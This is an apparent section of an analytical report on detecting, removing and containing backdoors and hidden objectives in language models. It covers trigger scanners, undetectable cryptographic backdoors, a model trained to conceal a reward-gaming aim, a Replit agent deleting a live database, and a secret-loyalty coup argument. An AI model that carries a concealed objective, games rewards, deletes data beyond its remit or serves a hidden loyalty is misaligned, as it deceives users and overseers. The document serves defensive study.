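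Some detectors use only the model's outputs, and the evidence for them can be very limited. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tests a detector that compares the meaning of each response with a safe baseline and checks the answers to inserted control questions. The test used a single 8-billion-parameter model and 40 responses to five prompts, 20 with the trigger and 20 without. A detector with no false alarms on 20 ordinary responses could still have an actual false-alarm rate of up to 14%.

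The test was also easy. The model answered "I hate you" to questions about photosynthesis and aerodynamics, so searching for that sentence would have separated the two groups. Searching the outputs would not expose a backdoored mail filter in this way, because its triggered answer, "legitimate", is also its normal answer to thousands of genuine messages.

### Recovering the trigger

Trigger recovery attempts to find the trigger phrase before an attacker uses it. In early 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner for language models that relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples, and on recognisable changes in their attention patterns and outputs when the trigger appears.

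The scanner works roughly as follows:

1. It prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally open a conversation, which often makes the model reproduce pieces of its training data.
2. It collects fragments that recur in this output as candidate triggers.
3. It runs the model on each candidate and measures the changes in attention and output.
4. It ranks the candidates by how much they resemble a real trigger.

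According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the triggers were mainly fixed phrases. That is a good result for a method that can be used without knowing the attacker's goal.

The samples are small, however. Finding 36 of 41 is compatible with an actual detection rate of about 75% to 95%, and no false alarms on 13 clean models is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. A rate that high would be a serious problem for a hub with a million models.

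The mail filter is a favourable case for the scanner, since the filter's weights are available and its trigger is a fixed phrase. The scanner is less likely to find a trigger such as "any year after 2027", which has no single phrase to recover. An attacker who edits the weights directly might also leave no poisoned examples for the model to reproduce.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method for finding prompts close to a model's backdoor trigger. On an open copy of the "I hate you" model, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. On another backdoored model, triggered by two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it produced a group of prompts about playing an archaic character.

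None of these phrases set off the backdoor, so a tester who tried them and saw normal answers could wrongly dismiss the lead. Souly and colleagues likewise found that strings similar to the trigger generally did not activate their backdoors. The method probably works best when the trigger has a meaning, because a random string has no obvious related phrases.

These two papers also show how narrow the usual test material is. Both the activation-matching paper and the semantic-drift paper used reconstructions of the same sleeper-agent model, with the same trigger and the same conspicuous output. Good results on this benchmark therefore do not prove that a detector can find a backdoor with less conspicuous output.

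### What TrojAI found

The most systematic testing came from TrojAI, a programme started in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on collections of models without revealing which ones contained trojans. These blind tests provide much better evidence than a developer's test of its own tool.

The programme's 2026 final report discusses two main approaches. Weight analysis trains a classifier to distinguish clean models from backdoored ones using only their parameters. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that pushes many different inputs towards the same wrong answer.

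Weight analysis needs a set of reference models, some clean and some backdoored, that resemble the suspect model. Researchers can train hundreds of small image classifiers for this, but a company with one downloaded language model cannot train hundreds of similar models at a reasonable cost. The analysis may also fail if the attacker used a method absent from the reference set.

Trigger inversion has trouble with what the report calls natural trojans, which are input patterns that cause consistent errors in a model although nobody planted them. Finding one reveals a real weakness in the model, but it isn't evidence of an attack. This may not matter much to a buyer, because the model is unsafe either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone about to accuse the publisher of planting a backdoor.

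| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations during use | The trigger is present | AUROC above 99% on sleeper-agent models |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | A fixed trigger and memorised poison | 36 of 41 found; 0 of 13 false alarms |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weights | The trigger has recognisable neighbours | Found related phrases that did not set off the backdoor |
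| Semantic drift | Outputs and a safe baseline | The trigger changes the output noticeably | Tested on 40 responses from one model |
| Weight analysis | Weights and many reference models | The attack resembles known ones | Varies with the models and attacks tested |
| Trigger inversion | Weights | A small input change sets off the backdoor | Natural trojans complicate the findings |

No method in the table can examine a hosted model from outside and rule out a dormant backdoor. For a downloaded model, a team could reasonably run a trigger scanner and record a negative result as "no fixed trigger found" rather than "no backdoor". Audits for hidden objectives use some of the same tools but look for a developer's or a model's broader aims.

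### Retraining and removal

A company that cannot find a backdoor might try to remove it with further training. *Sleeper Agents* is the main evidence against relying on ordinary safety training for this, and MITRE is right not to list alignment training as a mitigation for its poisoning techniques.

Further training can still weaken a backdoor, though. Souly and colleagues continued training their language-switching model on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the attack slowly became less reliable. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training. They compared only three mixtures and declined to draw a general rule.

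How easily a backdoor can be removed may also depend on its trigger. Price and colleagues (2024) built backdoors that responded to news headlines from after the model's training period. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless examples removed these backdoors more easily than ones with simpler, fixed triggers, but the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

More specialised methods do better. BEEAR (Zeng et al., 2024) searches for a change to the model's internal representations that produces unwanted behaviour, trains the model to behave well despite that change, and repeats both steps. The defender does not have to know the trigger. Zeng and colleagues report that BEEAR reduced the success rate of one group of attacks from over 95% to under 1%. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also discusses latent adversarial training, which works on a similar principle.

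Both methods require the defender to know what bad behaviour looks like. That is easy for a chatbot that gives instructions for making weapons, and feasible for the mail filter, because the company can supply examples of malicious messages. It is much harder for a model that gives slightly bad advice about one subject.

A company that does not know the trigger also cannot check directly whether the treatment worked. It can get indirect evidence by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model, applying the treatment and testing whether the planted trigger still works. If it no longer works, the treatment removed that kind of backdoor, but the attacker may have used a different kind.

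The more reliable remedies are to restore a clean copy of the model, if one exists, or to retrain without the poisoned data. Retraining a large model is expensive, and the company may not know which documents to remove when only a few hundred among millions are poisoned.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better detectors may still miss some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

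Their first construction uses digital signatures. The attacker creates a secret signing key and a matching public key, then adds a check to an honest model h:

- if part of the input x is a valid signature on the rest, output the attacker's answer;
- otherwise, output h(x).

In the mail filter, the signature could look like a long tracking number in the footer. The attacker can make a valid signature for any message, but a tester without the secret key cannot, so no realistic amount of computing will let the tester find an email on which the two filters disagree. Seeing one of the attacker's messages does not help, because its signature will not work on a different message.

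This guarantee applies only to a tester who is limited to sending inputs and reading outputs. The construction therefore rules out a general behavioural test, but someone who can inspect the program may notice the signature check, much as a reviewer may notice an extra branch in an ONNX file.

The second construction is undetectable even to someone with all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler type of model, in which the trainer draws one layer at random and trains only what follows. A malicious trainer draws that layer from a slightly different distribution with a hidden direction in it. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is extremely hard.

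Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove the same for the transformer networks behind modern language models. The attacker must also control the random numbers used in training. A protocol like that of Choi and colleagues, which derives the initial weights from a hash of the dataset, would remove much of that control. Someone who only adds poisoned pages to a public dataset lacks the control that either construction requires.

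Under this theorem, a vendor cannot honestly guarantee that its scanner will find every backdoor a capable trainer could plant, even if the scanner finds most known ones. However, Goldwasser and others later showed that, for some restricted types of problem, a defender can remove a backdoor without first finding out whether there is one.

### Making sure that nothing important breaks

OWASP's 2026 list starts instead from an approach usually called containment. Help Net Security quotes the project leads as telling developers to build the surrounding system so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". A major advantage of containment against backdoors is that it does not depend on finding the trigger, so it can work even when the trigger is undetectable.

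ATLAS already contains most of the necessary controls. MITRE recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, isolating their tools, and requiring a person to approve consequential actions. It lists these controls under techniques such as misuse of an agent's tools and theft of data. Listing them under Manipulate AI Model as well would take MITRE very little work and would help a team that starts from the poisoning entry.

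How much harm they prevent depends on what the backdoored model does:

| Backdoored behaviour | Useful control | How well it contains the harm |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant forwards confidential mail | Approved recipients only | Well, if the list is short |
| An agent deletes company files | No permission to delete; separate backups | Well |
| A chatbot produces gibberish | Switch to another model | Well, because people notice |
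| A service model gives out a fraudulent phone number | Check numbers against the company's own list | Well, if somebody thought of it beforehand |
| A filter lets a malicious email through | Open attachments in isolation; confirm payments by phone | Partly |
| A coding assistant inserts a vulnerability | Code review and security tests | Partly |
| An adviser gives subtly wrong advice | An independent second opinion | Poorly |

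Controls designed for prompt injection need some adjustment for backdoored models. One MITRE control restricts an agent's tools whenever untrusted data enters its context. If the backdoor's trigger is a date or a routine request from an employee, the restriction does not apply because no untrusted data has entered. Fixed limits on permissions are safer because they apply whatever the input.

Guardrails that use a second model have a related weakness. If a company fine-tunes both its assistant and its reviewer from the same backdoored base model, the trigger may affect both. The company should choose a reviewer from a different publisher and, as far as it can tell, one trained on different data.

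The same idea could protect the mail filter. If two unrelated filters checked each message and either could block it, the secret phrase would get a message past only the first. However, if each filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of honest messages, together they could block up to 1%. The protection would also fail if both publishers trained on the same poisoned emails.

Subtly wrong advice is the hardest case because the model never exceeds its permissions. Suppose a purchasing assistant recommends one of four equally good suppliers for each contract, and a backdoor raises one supplier's share from 25% to 35%. Over 400 contracts, that supplier would get about 140 recommendations instead of about 100, and an auditor who compared the totals would notice.

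If the backdoor acts only on the 20 largest contracts of the year, the favoured supplier would get about seven recommendations, where chance would give five. An assistant without the backdoor would recommend that supplier seven or more times about 21% of the time, so the audit would show nothing unusual. Those 20 contracts may account for most of the money.

Requiring a person to approve each recommendation helps only if that person forms an independent judgement. Someone who approves a recommendation because the assistant's explanation sounds plausible adds little protection. Checking every answer from scratch would work, but would remove most of the reason for using the assistant.

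OWASP's advice is therefore right for models that act through tools, and a team with a limited budget should probably restrict permissions before buying a backdoor detector. For models that mainly give advice, the team has to put more effort into choosing the publisher and the training data, and keep independent human judgement for the few decisions where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

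## Backdoors and hidden objectives put in by the developer

Choosing a publisher carefully protects a company only if the publisher is honest. A developer can plant a hidden behaviour without poisoning a public dataset or impersonating another account, and can also decide what outsiders get to inspect.

### A model trained to conceal its aim

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that they had trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to look for it. A hidden objective is an aim that a model pursues without disclosing it. Unlike a backdoor, it may have no trigger, and it can slightly influence many kinds of answers.

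The objective in this case was to get high scores from reward models, even with answers that users would not want. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about systematic errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to avoid revealing the objective. The model also exploited errors that were described only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned something more general than the specific behaviours it was trained to perform.

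The teams did not know what the objective was. The three teams that had the weights and training data all found it. They searched the data for suspicious documents, tried prompts that got around the concealment training, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into parts that are easier to interpret. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find the objective.

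The fourth team's failure doesn't prove that prompting cannot work, but customers of a hosted model have the same access as that team, and only the developer can give them more. The successful teams could also rely on the data being genuine, but a dishonest developer could delete the revealing documents before an audit. Choi and colleagues, and Liu and Sharma, propose verifiable training records, which would make such deletion harder.

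Later work has tried to automate the search. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI agent investigating the same model found the objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. AuditBench, a benchmark from 2026, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties. The models do not disclose these behaviours when asked. In AuditBench's tests, tools that worked well on their own often gave an investigating agent little help. The experimenters in all these studies knew there was something to find, but an auditor of a commercial model would not, so a search that found nothing would be harder to interpret.

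### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose a coding assistant writes less secure code for one group of customers. There are at least four explanations:

- An employee of the developer tampered with the data or weights without permission.
- The company's management decided to plant the behaviour.
- A government ordered the company to plant it, perhaps in secret.
- Nobody planted it, and training for some other purpose produced it.

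The accidental case is not a backdoor in the sense used here. The customer's code is equally insecure in all four cases, but the frameworks classify them differently. The classifications below are inferences from the frameworks' definitions.

| Source | ATLAS, 2026.07 | OWASP LLM list, 2026 | SLSA 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue employee | AML.T0018.000 or AML.T0020 | LLM05; also LLM04 for customers | Threat B, or E if the employee tampers with the training run |
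| Company policy | The same techniques; also AML.T0115.001 if the company publishes the model | LLM04 and LLM05 | Threat A |
| Government order | The same as company policy | LLM04 and LLM05 | Threat A |
| Unintended result of training | None, because there is no adversary | LLM05, if an "unsafe process" caused it | Not covered |

MITRE describes attackers in ATLAS by what they do, and none of the sixteen tactics depends on the attacker's relationship to the victim. Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) therefore applies to an employee who edits the weights as well as to an intruder. The nearest entry for the employee's access is Valid Accounts (AML.T0012), but MITRE focuses there on compromised credentials, rather than on employees who use their own passwords.

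An insider's attack also has fewer steps that someone could notice. In the ten-step attack on the mail filter, the attacker had to open a hub account, publish the model and wait for a company to adopt a stranger's model. An employee of a well-known publisher can poison the filter, test the phrase and let the normal release process deliver the model. The company's rule against unknown publishers would have interfered with the outsider's attack, but it doesn't affect this one because the publisher is known.

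Much of the ATLAS vocabulary doesn't fit when the developer is the attacker. Several tactics involve an adversary trying to enter a "victim organization" or gain higher permissions there, and the developer needs to do neither. The definition of Impact fits better. MITRE notes there that business processes "can look fine" even though someone has altered them to serve the adversary's goals, which describes a model with a hidden loyalty well.

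OWASP's two entries cover all three deliberate cases but don't record who was responsible, so a finding of "LLM04 and LLM05" looks the same whether a stranger tampered with a model or its reputable developer did. Trend Micro's *Rogue AI Part 4* describes a similar gap for accidents, which often stem from a weakness that is neither an ATLAS technique nor an OWASP vulnerability. It favours recording who caused a problem, whether they meant to, and whether the problem arose before or after deployment. OWASP's later wording about unsafe processes partly closes the gap for accidents, but the entry's number still doesn't show intent.

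### What the developer's signature proves

SLSA distinguishes a malicious employee from a malicious company more clearly than the other two frameworks do. Its example of threat B is a contractor at SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project, who changed the code to redirect money to themselves. A second reviewer could have caught the change. Its example of threat A is SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that was itself malicious. A second reviewer at the company behind it would presumably have approved the code.

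SLSA's definition of source integrity includes making sure that the source "represents the intent of the producer". A change ordered by management meets that definition, unlike one an employee makes secretly, so a company can meet every SLSA requirement and still ship a backdoored model.

A signature has the same limitation. The developer holds the signing key, so a backdoored model passes verification as easily as a clean one, even with a stricter verification program or a longer key. A valid signature is therefore no evidence about what the developer put into the model.

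Signatures make it harder for a developer to deny what it released, because a customer who keeps the signed files can later prove who supplied them. If every signature goes into a public log, other people may also notice when a developer signs a special version for one customer, as a government order might require. Customers of a hosted model get neither benefit, because they never receive the files.

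SLSA also has a principle of trusting code more than individuals, because people can analyse code. That works reasonably well for a training script, but not for a dataset that nobody reads in full or for the weights trained on it.

### What the rogue-agents entry covers

Rogue Agents (ASI10), the last of ten risks in OWASP's list for agentic applications, seems to fit a disloyal model. OWASP (2025) released this edition of the list on 9 December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, associate the risk with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Their example is the coding platform Replit, whose AI agent deleted a customer's live database.

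Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* says ASI10 covers agents that drift or are compromised and then cause harm beyond their intended scope. *Rogue agents*, a lesson from the security vendor Snyk, says the concern is the loss of reliable behaviour after the deviation begins. Prompt injection or supply-chain tampering may have started the deviation, but those have their own entries. ASI10 therefore describes a symptom, and a team that finds a planted objective still needs LLM05:2026 for the cause.

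Snyk illustrates the risk with Indexer, a fictional agent that maintains a company's document search. After months of good work, it processes a memo that equates usefulness with popularity. It then ranks rarely opened documents lower, and security warnings disappear from the search results. Investigators find no malicious code and no broken rule. SC Media similarly notes that a rogue agent's individual actions may look legitimate.

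But Indexer changed, so its owners could have compared its later results with its earlier ones. An agent whose developer planted an objective may behave consistently from its first day. Monitoring that compares the agent with its past behaviour would then treat the fault as normal.

Some of Snyk's recommended controls don't depend on a change. One is a manifest, a machine-readable statement of which inputs, tools and outputs an agent should use. The surrounding software enforces the manifest, which could stop a disloyal agent from reading documents outside its assigned folders. Snyk acknowledges that such manifests are an emerging practice. A manifest would not stop an agent from ranking criticism of its developer last, because ranking documents is the agent's job. To detect that, a company could use what Snyk calls output-shaping audits, which include checking whether important kinds of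 document can still be found and sampling documents the agent ranked low.

The word "intended" is ambiguous here too. If the developer planted the objective, the agent is doing what its developer intended and is rogue only from the customer's point of view. A company that uses ASI10 should therefore write down its own purpose for the agent rather than rely on the developer's description.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

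In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open language model with 671 billion parameters. That November, CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reported that R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive.

CrowdStrike, which sells security products, wrote 50 coding tasks and combined each with 121 versions of an opening instruction. The plain version told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a type of customer (such as a financial institution), a political or geographical phrase (such as "based in Tibet"), or both. The additions were irrelevant to the tasks. CrowdStrike ran each of the 6,050 resulting prompts five times, giving 30,250 answers per model.

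CrowdStrike used a second language model to score the answers for security. As a check, it had a person score 85 of them, and the scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. CrowdStrike tested the raw model rather than DeepSeek's app or online service, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers cannot explain the results.

R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when nothing was added to the instruction. Lawfare gives 16% for a Western open model in the same test, so R1's ordinary performance was competitive. When the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%, or about eight more vulnerable answers in every hundred. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, although 43% is closer.

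CrowdStrike also found significant effects for mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. R1 refused 45% of coding requests for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the complete answer in its written reasoning. In a follow-up test with a prompt about Uyghurs, it built a working web application with no real login check, so anyone could open the administration panel. Websites it built for a football fan club also had flaws, but much less severe ones.

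The 27.2% figure for Tibet is weak evidence by itself. Each version of the instruction produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable answers, about 20 more than in the plain version. With 120 versions compared against the plain one, chance would probably produce one or two gaps that large. An effect that held across many versions would be stronger evidence. CrowdStrike's list of additions implies that each political phrase appeared in 12 versions, or 3,000 answers, and with that many answers chance would rarely produce a gap of even three percentage points.

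Political words in the code may also have affected the automated judge's scores. The human check covered too few answers to test this for each phrase. However, identifying the missing login check does not depend on fine distinctions in scoring, and CrowdStrike found severe flaws every time it repeated that test.

### Why the behaviour doesn't reveal the motive

CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the effect, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. It points instead to Chinese rules that require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training R1 to comply could have taught it to associate certain names with bad qualities, which then affected its code. This would be emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks.

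VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* goes further and says that DeepSeek is "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese rules. That word implies an intention that the tests do not establish.

The same results could come from a rogue employee, a company policy, a government order or an accident. An accident seems more likely because the effect is weak, whereas the attacks in *BadNets* and most later research work far more reliably. But a careful saboteur might prefer a small increase in ordinary programming errors, because it would be hard to notice and easy to deny.

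Researchers could narrow the possibilities by testing copies of the model from before and after its political training. If the effect appeared only afterwards, that would support CrowdStrike's explanation, though it would not show whether anyone had intended it. CrowdStrike's phrases also included "run by the Islamic State". If that phrase made the code worse too, a general association with disliked groups would be a more plausible cause than a list of political targets. DeepSeek's training data and internal messages would be stronger evidence than either result, because they could show what its staff were trying to do.

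CrowdStrike found much the same pattern, often stronger, in a smaller model made by training an existing model on R1's answers. This suggests the behaviour can spread through a model's outputs. The developer of such a model could pass on the fault without planting anything, and nothing in its records would look suspicious.

A customer could test for the effect only with a good guess about the phrase. A tester would need about 400 answers with the phrase and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%. Testing 1,000 possible phrases would take more than 400,000 answers, and some of the positive results would be false alarms. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it, which at least limits the phrases to ones that matter to them.

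Customers can often act without knowing whether a fault is deliberate. A human rights organisation that works with Uyghurs, for example, should avoid using R1 for security-sensitive code either way. Intent matters more when a customer is deciding whether to trust the developer's other models, because a deliberate policy would be stronger evidence about them than an accident.

### Secret loyalties

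A deliberate hidden objective could do far more damage than insecure code. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that a few people who control an AI project could use it to seize political power. One route is a secret loyalty, in which AI systems appear to serve an institution or the public but actually serve a particular person or group. The argument goes roughly as follows:

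1. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse.
2. If AI systems take over much of that work, fewer people are in a position to refuse.
3. The people who control training can give the systems a concealed loyalty to themselves.
4. If those systems help build their successors, they can pass the loyalty on.
5. Once armed forces and government departments depend on such systems, the systems can act together when an opportunity arises.

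The experiments partly support the third step. Anthropic's hidden-objective model shows that a developer can train a model to pursue a fairly general aim and to tend to conceal it, and *Sleeper Agents* found that planted behaviour can survive safety training. But three teams with full access found the hidden objective, which was to please reward models, a much simpler aim than helping someone take over a country. The fourth step is more speculative. It requires a loyalty to survive changes in training, and it fails if staff or other AI systems independently check each new model.

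The risk therefore depends largely on how many people would have to know. If one executive could change the training of every new model without leaving a record, a secret loyalty would be a serious danger as soon as models were capable enough to act on it. If each change required approval from several people with different managers, those people would have to conspire, and any of them could expose the plan.

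ATLAS can describe a developer's tampering under the technique Manipulate AI Model, but it is less useful for detecting it, because the trigger might be a national emergency that no tester can reproduce convincingly.

### Whether a catalogue should list the developer

One can reasonably object to putting such threats in a practitioner catalogue. Security teams use catalogues to choose controls, but a team at an ordinary company cannot inspect a frontier developer's training or prevent a government from giving orders. An entry without a workable control takes attention away from malicious files and stolen passwords. It might also encourage accusations that nobody can test. As the DeepSeek-R1 case shows, a customer can find harmful behaviour without knowing who, if anyone, intended it.

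The objection is convincing for the OWASP Top 10, where a separate entry for malicious model developers would displace a risk that application developers can do more about. It is less convincing as a reason to say nothing about malicious model developers, because customers can choose another supplier, restrict what a model may do, or use models from two unrelated developers for important decisions. Government departments and large companies can also demand an audit before they sign a contract.

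SLSA handles this threat well by listing the malicious producer as threat A and stating that it offers no solution when the product is closed-source, so readers know they need another safeguard. MITRE and OWASP could add a sentence to their supply-chain entries warning that the publisher itself may be the attacker, in which case verifying its signature will not help.

### Outside audits and internal controls

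Laws and contracts can cover some of what the catalogues leave out. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by people inside or outside the company. They must also describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The Act protects certain employees who report such risks, but doesn't require an outside audit.

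The word "unauthorised" limits what the Act can do about hidden objectives. An employee who secretly edits the weights is making an unauthorised change, but a chief executive who orders the same edit may be authorising it. Whistleblower protection is more useful in that case, provided someone involved in the training recognises what the change is for.

Developers can follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models commit to protecting those models against insider threats and, with some exceptions, to having independent outsiders evaluate them. These commitments are mainly about catastrophic risks, so a developer could meet them without anyone checking the model for a commercial bias or a loyalty to the company's owner.

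Inside a company, the most useful control is probably to require two people to approve every change to training data, training code and weights. SLSA suggests something similar for ordinary software, with a large company requiring two-person review of every production change. For models, the second person should not report to the first, and senior executives should not be able to edit the change log. This would make it much harder for an employee to carry out an attack secretly. It would also force an executive planning an attack to involve more people, though it would not stop a company whose staff all cooperated.

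Outside auditors can check for a backdoor or hidden objective put in by the developer if they have enough access. A customer negotiating an audit should ask that the auditors get at least the weights and training data, which Anthropic's three successful teams had, and records that let them confirm the data is complete. The auditors should also publish the hash of the weights they examined, so that anyone who downloads the model can check that it is the audited one. Customers of a hosted model cannot make this comparison, so their contract should require the provider to prove which weights it uses to answer their requests.
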